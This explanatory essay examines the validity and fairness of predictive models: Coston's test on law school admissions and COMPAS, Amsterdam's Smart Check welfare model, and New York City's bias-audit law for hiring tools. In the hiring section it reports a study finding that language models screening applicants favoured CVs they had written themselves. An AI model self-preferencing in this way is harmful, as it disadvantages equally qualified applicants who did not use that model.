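Coston tested each model against gender and then race. All three passed the gender test (p-values near 0), and none passed the race test (p-values near 1). For the plain model, race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of students and the worst-predicted for 5%. Gender was the best-predicted for 2.4% and the worst for 45.7%.

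Every student in the top tenth of the plain model's ranking was white, and 64% of them got above-median first-year grades. The model's inputs help explain why the group was all white, since *Measuring “Up”* (2025) notes that LSAT scores and final undergraduate grades both differ by race.

### The same test on COMPAS

Courts want a recidivism score to do more than pick out young defendants, who are arrested again more often than older ones. Coston therefore tested whether COMPAS scores in the Broward County data predict re-arrest within two years better than they predict being under 25. The scores did not pass, with a p-value of about 1. A new model that Coston trained on the same data did not pass either, so the problem is not limited to COMPAS's secret formula.

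The result for race was closer. The p-value was 0.0255, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025, which applied because the scores had already failed to pass on age. If Coston had tested race first, at the full 5% level, the scores would have passed. An appendix also lists the same comparison as a pass, with a p-value near 0. The result is therefore too uncertain to support a firm conclusion about race.

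Coston treats re-arrest as permissible only to demonstrate the method, and a pass would not make it a good proxy for offending.

### How much of the result comes from base rates

Log loss depends partly on how common an outcome is. In Coston's law school data 93% of students are white, while about half have above-median grades. Suppose a model gives every student the same score. Once calibrated, it will give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss will be

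−(0.93 ln 0.93 + 0.07 ln 0.07) = 0.25

for race, but −ln 0.5 = 0.69 for grades. This constant guess contains no information about any student, yet by log loss it predicts race far better than grades.

Calibration cannot remove the difference. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out a standard decomposition:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Discrimination is how well the predictions separate people who have the outcome from those who do not. Uncertainty is the loss from always predicting the base rate. Better calibration reduces only the first term. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applies the decomposition to log loss as well as other measures of error. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares these terms only within each dataset, since the share of positive cases varies between datasets.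 That share also varies between outcomes in Coston's data.

Coston had good reason to calibrate. Without calibration, the plain model passed the test for race, and Coston attributes this to comparing raw predictions with outcomes that have different base rates. A raw forecast of above-median grades is usually near 50%, which is a very poor estimate of the chance that a student is white. Platt scaling corrects this, largely by building the 93% base rate into the formula. The base rates made the test less likely to find that the model predicted race before calibration, and more likely to find it afterwards.

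The next table shows estimates of the size of this effect. The first column of numbers gives Coston's average difference in log loss, where a positive number means the model had a lower loss on the impermissible proxy. The second, which is not from Coston's paper, gives the difference that constant guesses would produce.

| Comparison | Reported difference | From constant guesses | Remainder | AUC, permissible | AUC, impermissible |
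|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions: race and first-year grades | +0.50 | +0.44 | +0.06 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Admissions: gender and first-year grades | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.04 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS: under 25 and re-arrest | +0.14 | +0.17 | −0.03 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS: race and re-arrest | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The calculation for gender uses the 56% share of men that *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) reports for the law school data. For COMPAS, if 45% of defendants were re-arrested, Coston's published error rates imply that about 21% of defendants were under 25 and 51% were Black.

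Base rates account for nearly nine tenths of the race difference in admissions. For age in COMPAS, they account for more than the whole difference, and the remainder slightly favours re-arrest. These remainders are rough. Coston's paper gives the white share as both 93% and 94%, and using 94% would halve the remainder for admissions. With squared error (the Brier score) instead of log loss, the reported race difference is 0.19, and constant guesses alone would produce a difference of 0.185. Coston found the same results with both measures, but that doesn't remove the problem, because both depend on base rates.

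The rank test has the same weakness. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives bar passage rates of 92.1% for white students and 72.3% for others, or about 91% overall if 93% of students are white. A constant guess would then make race the best-predicted outcome for the 93% of students who are white and the worst-predicted for the other 7%, compared with 91% and 5% for Coston's model. The constant guess would also pass on gender, with an average rank of about 2.8, so it would get the same two verdicts as Coston's model without using any information about individual students.

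The 91% figure also depends on missing records. The usual version of the data is 84% white, but Coston notes that the version in the experiment lost some observations, particularly for non-white people. If 84% of students were white, passing the bar would be more common than being white, and a constant guess would predict race best for only about 7% of students. The guess would still fail the test, because its average rank would be about 2.2.

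Coston's test of family income shows the problem most clearly. About 8% of the students came from the highest income group, and the plain model could barely identify them, with an AUC of 0.54 against 0.65 for cumulative grades. It still had a lower loss on income than on grades for 92% of students, and did not pass the test. The 92% matches the share of students outside the highest income group.

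Coston checked the method by treating cumulative grades as if they were an impermissible outcome and comparing them with first-year grades. As expected, the model did not pass. But both outcomes have a base rate of about 50%, so this check could not show the effect of unequal base rates.

### What AUC adds

AUC avoids this particular problem. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found that AUC barely changed as the share of positive cases varied, while most other measures did change. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) likewise argues that the meaning of AUC does not depend on class balance.

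By this measure, the race finding in admissions holds up well. The plain model separates white from non-white students much better than it separates good from weak first-year students, and better than it predicts who will pass the bar. The missing records leave some doubt, because AUC can change if the missing students differ from the rest. In COMPAS, AUC is slightly higher for re-arrest than for age, whereas the loss comparison pointed the other way. The gap is only about 0.01, which is too small to show that the score does much more than identify young people.

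Coston's paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.99 for race, which is less damning than it looks. According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a random classifier's score on average precision, a closely related statistic, equals the base rate, which here would be 0.93.

Coston objects to AUC because it covers every threshold, including many that no school would use, and because comparing two values does not show whether the difference is significant. A confidence interval for the difference would answer the second objection. A developer could also keep the loss comparison but divide each loss by the loss of a constant guess, or reweight the test data so that both outcomes are equally common. Running the test on a constant guess before trusting any result would take almost no effort.

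### Rethinking the task before adjusting the model

Coston says the test is not a fairness metric, although it can have implications for fairness. A fairness audit requires people to choose a metric and decide how large a gap to tolerate, and the COMPAS dispute stalled over those choices. Coston's test requires neither choice because it compares outcomes, not groups. *Analysis of Differential Prediction of Law School Performance by Race/Ethnicity*, from LSAC, which makes the LSAT, does compare groups. It examines whether the LSAT predicts grades fairly across racial groups. An admissions score could predict grades equally well in every group and still separate the groups better than it predicts grades.

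The two kinds of check also lead to different remedies. Developers often respond to a fairness gap by retraining the model with a penalty for unequal results. Coston argues that when a model does not pass the validity test, they should return to how they formulated the problem and reconsider the data, the design and whether prediction suits the task at all. Changing the model repeatedly until it passes would make the p-value meaningless.

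The model trained to hide race illustrates the argument, but less strongly than its test result suggests. It would probably have failed even if the training had removed every trace of race, because a model that makes the same prediction for every student also fails. The AUCs are more informative, because they show that the model still separated students by race (0.64) slightly better than by first-year grades (0.60). It was also still predicting first-year grades, whether or not those are what the school cares about.

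However, in the adjusted model's top tenth, 94% of students were white, close to white students' share of the whole group, and 63% got above-median first-year grades, compared with 64% in the plain model's top tenth. A school that used the adjusted model to admit only the top tenth would have removed most of the racial imbalance and still admitted almost as many students with above-median grades. If first-year grades were the right target, that would be a strong case for adjusting the model.

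Many law schools would say they want to train good lawyers, and *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* (2018) reports that LSAT scores and undergraduate grades mostly do not predict professional competence. But changing the label alone would not necessarily help. When Coston retrained the plain model to predict bar passage instead of first-year grades, its AUC for race was 0.90, almost the same as before. With only two inputs, both differing by race, the two models ranked students similarly.

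A school may therefore need new information about its applicants as well as a better target. *Measuring “Up”* studied 5,599 students at 14 law schools and found that improvement in grades during college was associated with higher first-year law school grades and did not vary substantially by race. That makes grade improvement a promising input, but first-year grades are a distant proxy for competence as a lawyer.

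## Amsterdam's welfare application model

Amsterdam corrected a model for bias before anyone had established that it was useful. In 2019 the city's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model meant to pick out social assistance applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could use risk profiling properly, because the practice had just helped cause a national scandal over childcare benefits. Reporters later found bias in Rotterdam's welfare fraud model as well.

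According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city set out its criteria for success in internal documents. The model should lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share of them ending in rejection. It should also avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers.

A caseworker who finds an application suspicious can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments may stop in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

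### Fifteen features and a subjective label

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that works out a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so staff can see how much a feature such as an applicant's assets raised or lowered the score. Smart Check used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

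The construct was whether an application was unlawful or seriously wrong. The label was "investigation worthy". The city took it from about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that it was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to see a problem in a foreigner's paperwork, the model would learn that foreigners' applications had more problems.

The training data also had a selective labels problem, like the one in Allegheny County, because they covered only people whom the city had investigated. More than half of these cases were labeled positive, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model had therefore learned to distinguish among cases that had already raised suspicion, but the city planned to use it on everyone who applied.

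### One model, four comparisons

The city gave reporters its code and ran their tests on data it could not legally release, returning only the totals. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
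| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the fourth it treated Dutch applicants worse, because its flags on them were more likely to be mistakes.

The second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the "false positive share", connects the other three. If *p* is the base rate, then

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − *p*) = false discovery rate × selection rate.

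Dividing the share of applicants who were wrongly flagged by the false positive rate gives 1 − *p*, the proportion of applicants with nothing worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants this is 17.68/43.88, or 40%, so their base rate was about 60%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70/25.86, or 53%, so their base rate was about 47%.

The false positive rate was 1.70 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, but the share of the whole group wrongly flagged was 1.29 times as high. The gap was smaller because a lower share of non-Dutch applicants had applications labelled as not worth investigating, and only those could be wrongly flagged. The false discovery rate was lower for non-Dutch applicants because the model's many extra flags went to a group with more positive labels. These comparisons assume the labels are correct. If caseworkers labelled some sound non-Dutch applications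 as worth investigating, the true base rate was below 60% and some flags counted as correct were mistakes.

The same figures show that the model had little ability to distinguish applications that warranted investigation from those that did not. It classified 58% of non-Dutch applicants correctly, while flagging all of them would have been correct for 60%. For Dutch applicants, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 53% for flagging nobody. It missed 41% of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation and 56% of the Dutch ones.

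### Why the city counted people wrongly flagged

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that the serious harm was being investigated without cause, and that each group should bear the same amount of that harm. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions more than the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

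That choice is defensible, but if the share were 13.7% in both groups and the base rates stayed the same, a non-Dutch applicant with a clean file would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. Someone who cares most about how the city treats people who did nothing wrong would prefer to equalise the false positive rate. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, argue that such value judgements are inseparable from the technical work of modelling, and that the general principles of Dutch administrative law are too abstract to settle them.

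### Reweighting the past

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year, and specialists re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts also tested the caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, but the model's bias was larger overall.

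The team then reweighted the training data. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants are labelled investigation worthy. The 60 non-Western applicants with that label each get a weight of 0.83, and the other 40 each get 1.25. The weights are reversed for Western applicants, with 1.25 for each of the 40 who have the label and 0.83 for each of the 60 who don't. Each group then counts as 50 cases with the label and 50 without, so features that correlate with nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

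Reweighting has the same effect whether the original difference came from prejudiced caseworkers or from real errors in the applications. It doesn't correct individual labels or add information about which applications are faulty.

In testing, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted. The city did not try to correct other disparities, and men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city never checked, had widened to the parents' disadvantage.

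In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

### The 2023 pilot

In the pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, and each was hardly more likely to find a faulty application than under the old process.

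openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a kinder account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method, false positives fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. These accounts can't both be right about false positives. If the city investigates more people and the success rate stays about the same, more of them will have done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports is the better source here because it published its analysis and data, while the platform's summary has no figures. Its evidence has gaps too. The city could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets, and because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

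"Inconclusive" is a fair description of the bias result, though. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is 22% more women than men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, chance would be much less likely to produce the same percentage gap.

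Sources disagree about when the pilot ran. The Algorithm Register announced it for April to July 2023, openresearch.amsterdam dates it from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. April to August is the best supported, since the city's own sources agree on the start. June may be when the model began screening every incoming application, because the Pulitzer Center article describes an initial phase with a limited set of applications that staff reviewed in parallel.

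The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in late November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in autumn 2024, but this must be a mistake, because in March 2024 Meuwese and colleagues already described Smart Check as discontinued. The council endorsed the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024.

### What a higher threshold could have fixed

The model produced a surplus of investigations because it was trained on data in which half the cases were positive, which made its scores too high for a population in which few are. Suppose that 7% of real applications deserve investigation and that the two populations are otherwise alike. Correcting a score then requires multiplying its odds by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 in the training data but only 0.096 among real applicants, or a probability of about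 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of being faulty, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

The 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged. The share that were faulty was probably lower, so this calculation can't establish the right threshold. But Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

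The model might have proved useful with a higher threshold. In the pilot, it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags were correct. To flag as many people, caseworkers would probably have had to include weaker cases, so the model might have been more accurate than they were at an equal number of flags. The pilot therefore didn't establish whether the model was useful.

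Changing the threshold could not have fixed the label or improved the order in which the model ranked applications. A higher threshold would have wrongly flagged fewer applicants in every group, but it would not reliably have removed the bias, because the gap between groups depends on which applicants remain above the threshold. The city could have set separate thresholds for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants to equalize the shares wrongly flagged, but it would then have treated identical applications differently because of nationality, which it had kept out of the model.

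### Trade-offs between measures

After the reweighting, the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants narrowed, but the gap in false discovery rates widened. Lighthouse Reports says that when base rates differ, reducing bias under one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it under another.

As the COMPAS dispute showed, unequal base rates prevent an imperfect model from equalising every error rate at once, but they do not prevent it from narrowing one gap without widening the others. Suppose Amsterdam had randomly cancelled one in three of its original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants. The table shows the size of the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on each measure, in percentage points, regardless of which group is worse off.

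| Gap between groups | Original model | After cancelling flags |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Four gaps shrink and the fifth does not change. This would be a bad policy because it discards correct flags along with mistaken ones and exempts people from checks based on their nationality. But it shows that the trade-off in Amsterdam was specific to this model and this correction. A more accurate model could have narrowed all five gaps.

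The city's preferred measure, the false positive share, is easier to reconcile with other measures than the whack-a-mole comparison suggests. It equals the selection rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so a model that equalises those two across groups also equalises the share, whatever the base rates. The false positive rates would still differ when base rates differ.

### Bad luck, a bad label or a bad idea

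Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to continue. The team could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, but some members thought another 12 months of testing and refinement might settle the question. The small numbers give this view some support, since more data would have shown whether the reversal was real. A better threshold would also have made the comparison with caseworkers fairer. However, the alderman stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty, and no amount of testing can provide that certainty.

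More testing would also have relied on the same kind of label. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on past investigations would inherit their biases. The label may also help explain the reversal. In both the pilot and the old process, investigators most often cleared flagged women and Dutch nationals. If investigators clear those groups more readily, any screening method will appear biased against them. Nobody has tested this explanation. A test would require several investigators to judge the same applications without knowing who had applied.

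The people the model would screen objected to the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and other variables, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group, but whether the processing was proportionate depends on evidence as well as values. The city replied that a better model would reduce needless investigations, but the pilot led to more of them.

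Welfare recipients elsewhere may be just as wary of AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who do not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when rewarded for accurate guesses. Offering a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, considered the project "fundamentally a bad idea" despite its bias tests and human rights assessment. He pointed out that balancing the results by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for this could in turn miss a smaller group. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was needed. His second reason is stronger. Caseworkers can also treat people unequally, so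 the risk counts against a model only if the model makes things worse or brings too little benefit to justify it.

The city stressed that Smart Check only advised. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) explains why such steps may not be enough legally. European data protection rules restrict decisions based solely on profiling, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the bank that receives it nearly always follows it. Whether the rules restrict Smart Check's flags therefore depends largely on what staff do with them.

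Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on risk profiling by governments, which public bodies should stop at once (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, agrees only in part. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says that these methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot establish whether it is justified. A developer can equalise a statistic in countless ways, many of which don't serve the purpose of equalising it. Weerts still thinks profiling could be acceptable in some cases, but doubts that doing it well is worthwhile.

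Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It then went back to caseworkers, though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regards going back as a decision too, and the ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. These are good reasons to doubt that cancelling Smart Check made the process fair. They do not show that the city should have kept the model, which had yet to prove better than the caseworkers at anything. The city has several times postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases.

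De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. Its developers would still need a sound label, because the city has no record of everyone who qualifies. But a false positive would only result in an unnecessary letter, whereas one from Smart Check could result in an investigator visiting someone's home.

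## Hiring tools and New York City's bias audit law

Amsterdam's criteria for Smart Check covered both accuracy and bias. New York City set a narrower test for the software that employers use to sort job applicants. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits compare how often a tool favours each demographic group, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the people it favours are good at the job.

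### What an employer must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for hiring or promotion, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The rules reprinted with City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same product and have different duties if only one of them gives its score more weight than the interview.

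An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no job with or financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest group's rate:

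impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The employer must publish the rates and ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. At least ten business days ahead, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

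The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 75% for Hispanic men and 25% for Asian women, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under the law, an employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without showing that culture fit is related to the work.

The median is also a poor substitute for the threshold an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which means parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio at that threshold is 0.25.

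### A random score and a good test

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a translation agency. More of the women have studied translation, so 400 of them would do the job well, compared with 200 of the men. The agency can interview 620 people and considers two tools for choosing them. One gives every applicant a random number. The other scores a short translation and selects 80% of the good translators and 10% of the rest, among both women and men.

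| | Random number | Translation test |
|---|---|---|
| Women invited | 310 | 380 |
| Men invited | 310 | 240 |
| Impact ratio for men | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Good translators among the 620 | 186 (30%) | 480 (77%) |

An auditor following the city's rules would report a perfect result for the random number and a poor one for the test. A flawless test would get an even worse result, a ratio of 0.50, because the employer would invite only the 400 women and 200 men who can do the job.

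A low ratio can still be a problem. A real agency would have to judge performance by something like supervisors' ratings, and if supervisors underrated men, some of the gap between 400 and 200 would come from label bias.

The random number gets its perfect result only because the groups are large. The city's culture-fit example has 168 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race, two of which contain only four people. If a tool scored these applicants at random, the chance that every combination's ratio would reach 0.8 is well under 1 in 500. One auditor interviewed in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said the law departs from the usual statistical practice, in which the analyst chooses the group to protect before looking at the data. The law instead divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, which makes chance differences look like disparities.

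### The older order of questions

American employment law already addressed tests that produce unequal results. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. The court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such requirements even if the employer does not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and Congress wrote the rule against it into the statute in 1991.

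A rejected man who sued the translation agency would begin by showing that the test selects men at a much lower rate than women. The agency would then have to prove that the test is job-related and a business necessity. It could point out that 77% of the people the test selects are good translators. The man could still win if he identified another method that would serve the agency just as well with less effect on men, and the agency refused to adopt it. If more men failed because of a strict time limit, and speed did not matter in the job, an untimed version might qualify.

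The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how to answer these questions. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A smaller gap can also be evidence of adverse impact if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may not be if only a few people applied.

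An employer whose test has an adverse impact can defend it with three kinds of evidence:

- *Criterion-related* evidence is a statistical relationship between test results and performance in the job. The agency could compare translators' marks with the number of errors clients later found in their work.
- *Content* evidence shows that the test is a representative sample of the work. A short translation has this for a translator, but a personality quiz does not.
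- *Construct* evidence shows that the test measures a characteristic, such as attention to detail, and that people need this characteristic to do the job well.

The guidelines do not allow a test's reputation, its name, testimonials or promotional literature to replace such evidence, but they require no validity study for a test without adverse impact. The random number would therefore have been safe under the older law too, because Title VII is meant to prevent discrimination and leaves employers free to spend money on tools that don't work. When a tool has a low ratio, federal law requires the employer to prove that the tool works, whereas the city's law only requires the employer to publish the ratio.

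### What federal agencies still enforce

Much of the federal enforcement behind that order of questions has since ended. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination instead, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains.

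On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that the agency's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal results regardless of its likely intent. The opinion also rejects the EEOC's requirements for validation studies, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).

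The opinion did not abolish disparate-impact liability. It binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Illinois, for example, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

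The EEOC is also withdrawing its own part of the guidelines. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines (agenda quoted in National Law Review). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

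Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. In July 2026 the commission published a proposal in the Federal Register to abolish the form, and in December it voted 2–1 to end the data collection (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). New York City may have to write its own categories, and employers will have one less reason to collect the data that auditors need.

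The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which would make the vendor liable as well as its customers. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over from across the country to join the age claim. Neither order decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

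The case may reveal less about validity than a race claim would, because the defendant in an age claim has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. That is easier than proving business necessity.

### Whether the tools work

Independent testers have mostly examined reliability, because they can do so without data on job performance. In *Objective or Biased* (2021), Harlan and Schnuck, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested software from the Munich company Retorio that infers personality traits from short videos. Scores changed when an actress put on glasses or a headscarf, and when there was a bookshelf in the background. Retorio replied that human interviewers also take appearance and setting into account. That is probably true, but it is a weak defence of a product sold as more objective than interviewers.

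In the same year, Schellmann and Wall tried two interview tools for *MIT Technology Review*. One reporter answered questions from one of them, MyInterview, by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud. The software transcribed the German as meaningless English and rated the speaker a 73% match for the job. A psychologist working with the company explained that the software had judged personality from the speaker's intonation. Fred Oswald, an industrial psychologist at Rice University, told the reporters that intonation is not a fair, reliable or valid basis for hiring.

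Written assessments have similar problems. Rhea and colleagues (2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality from a CV or an online profile, and concluded that neither was stable enough to be a valid test. Crystal, for example, often gave the same CV different scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. Their reasoning is sound, because a person's character does not depend on a file format, but the result applies only to the versions of the two products they audited.

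Industrial psychologists can make a better case for automated interviews than the vendors did in their replies. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, are among the best predictors of job performance. Sackett and colleagues (2022) put their average correlation with performance at 0.42, where 1 is perfect prediction. Software that scored these interviews the way a good interviewer does could have much of the same validity. Hickman and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in personality assessments from video interviews. Models trained on interviewers' ratings of candidates had better evidence of validity than models trained on candidates' descriptions of themselves. However, matching an interviewer's ratings is only a proxy for predicting job performance.

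Vendors have also changed their products. HireVue, one of the largest sellers of video interviews, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, saying the visual data added little to what it could learn from their words. But vendors' public claims have tended to focus on fairness. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined what 18 vendors of applicant assessments had published and found that the specific claims about bias concerned the four-fifths rule.

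Language models have since taken over some of this work, and the evidence is mixed. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at a recruitment firm that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after a month. This is much stronger evidence than a vendor's accuracy figure because the experiment used random assignment and followed people into the job. It supports using AI to conduct interviews, but it did not test whether AI can choose the candidates.

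*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu et al., 2025) found that language models choosing between applicants favoured CVs they had written themselves. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because the model is partly measuring which software an applicant used. A bias audit would detect this preference only if some groups used that software more than others.

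### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 to learn how many were following the law. They spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

Outsiders cannot tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. The study calls this situation "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York.

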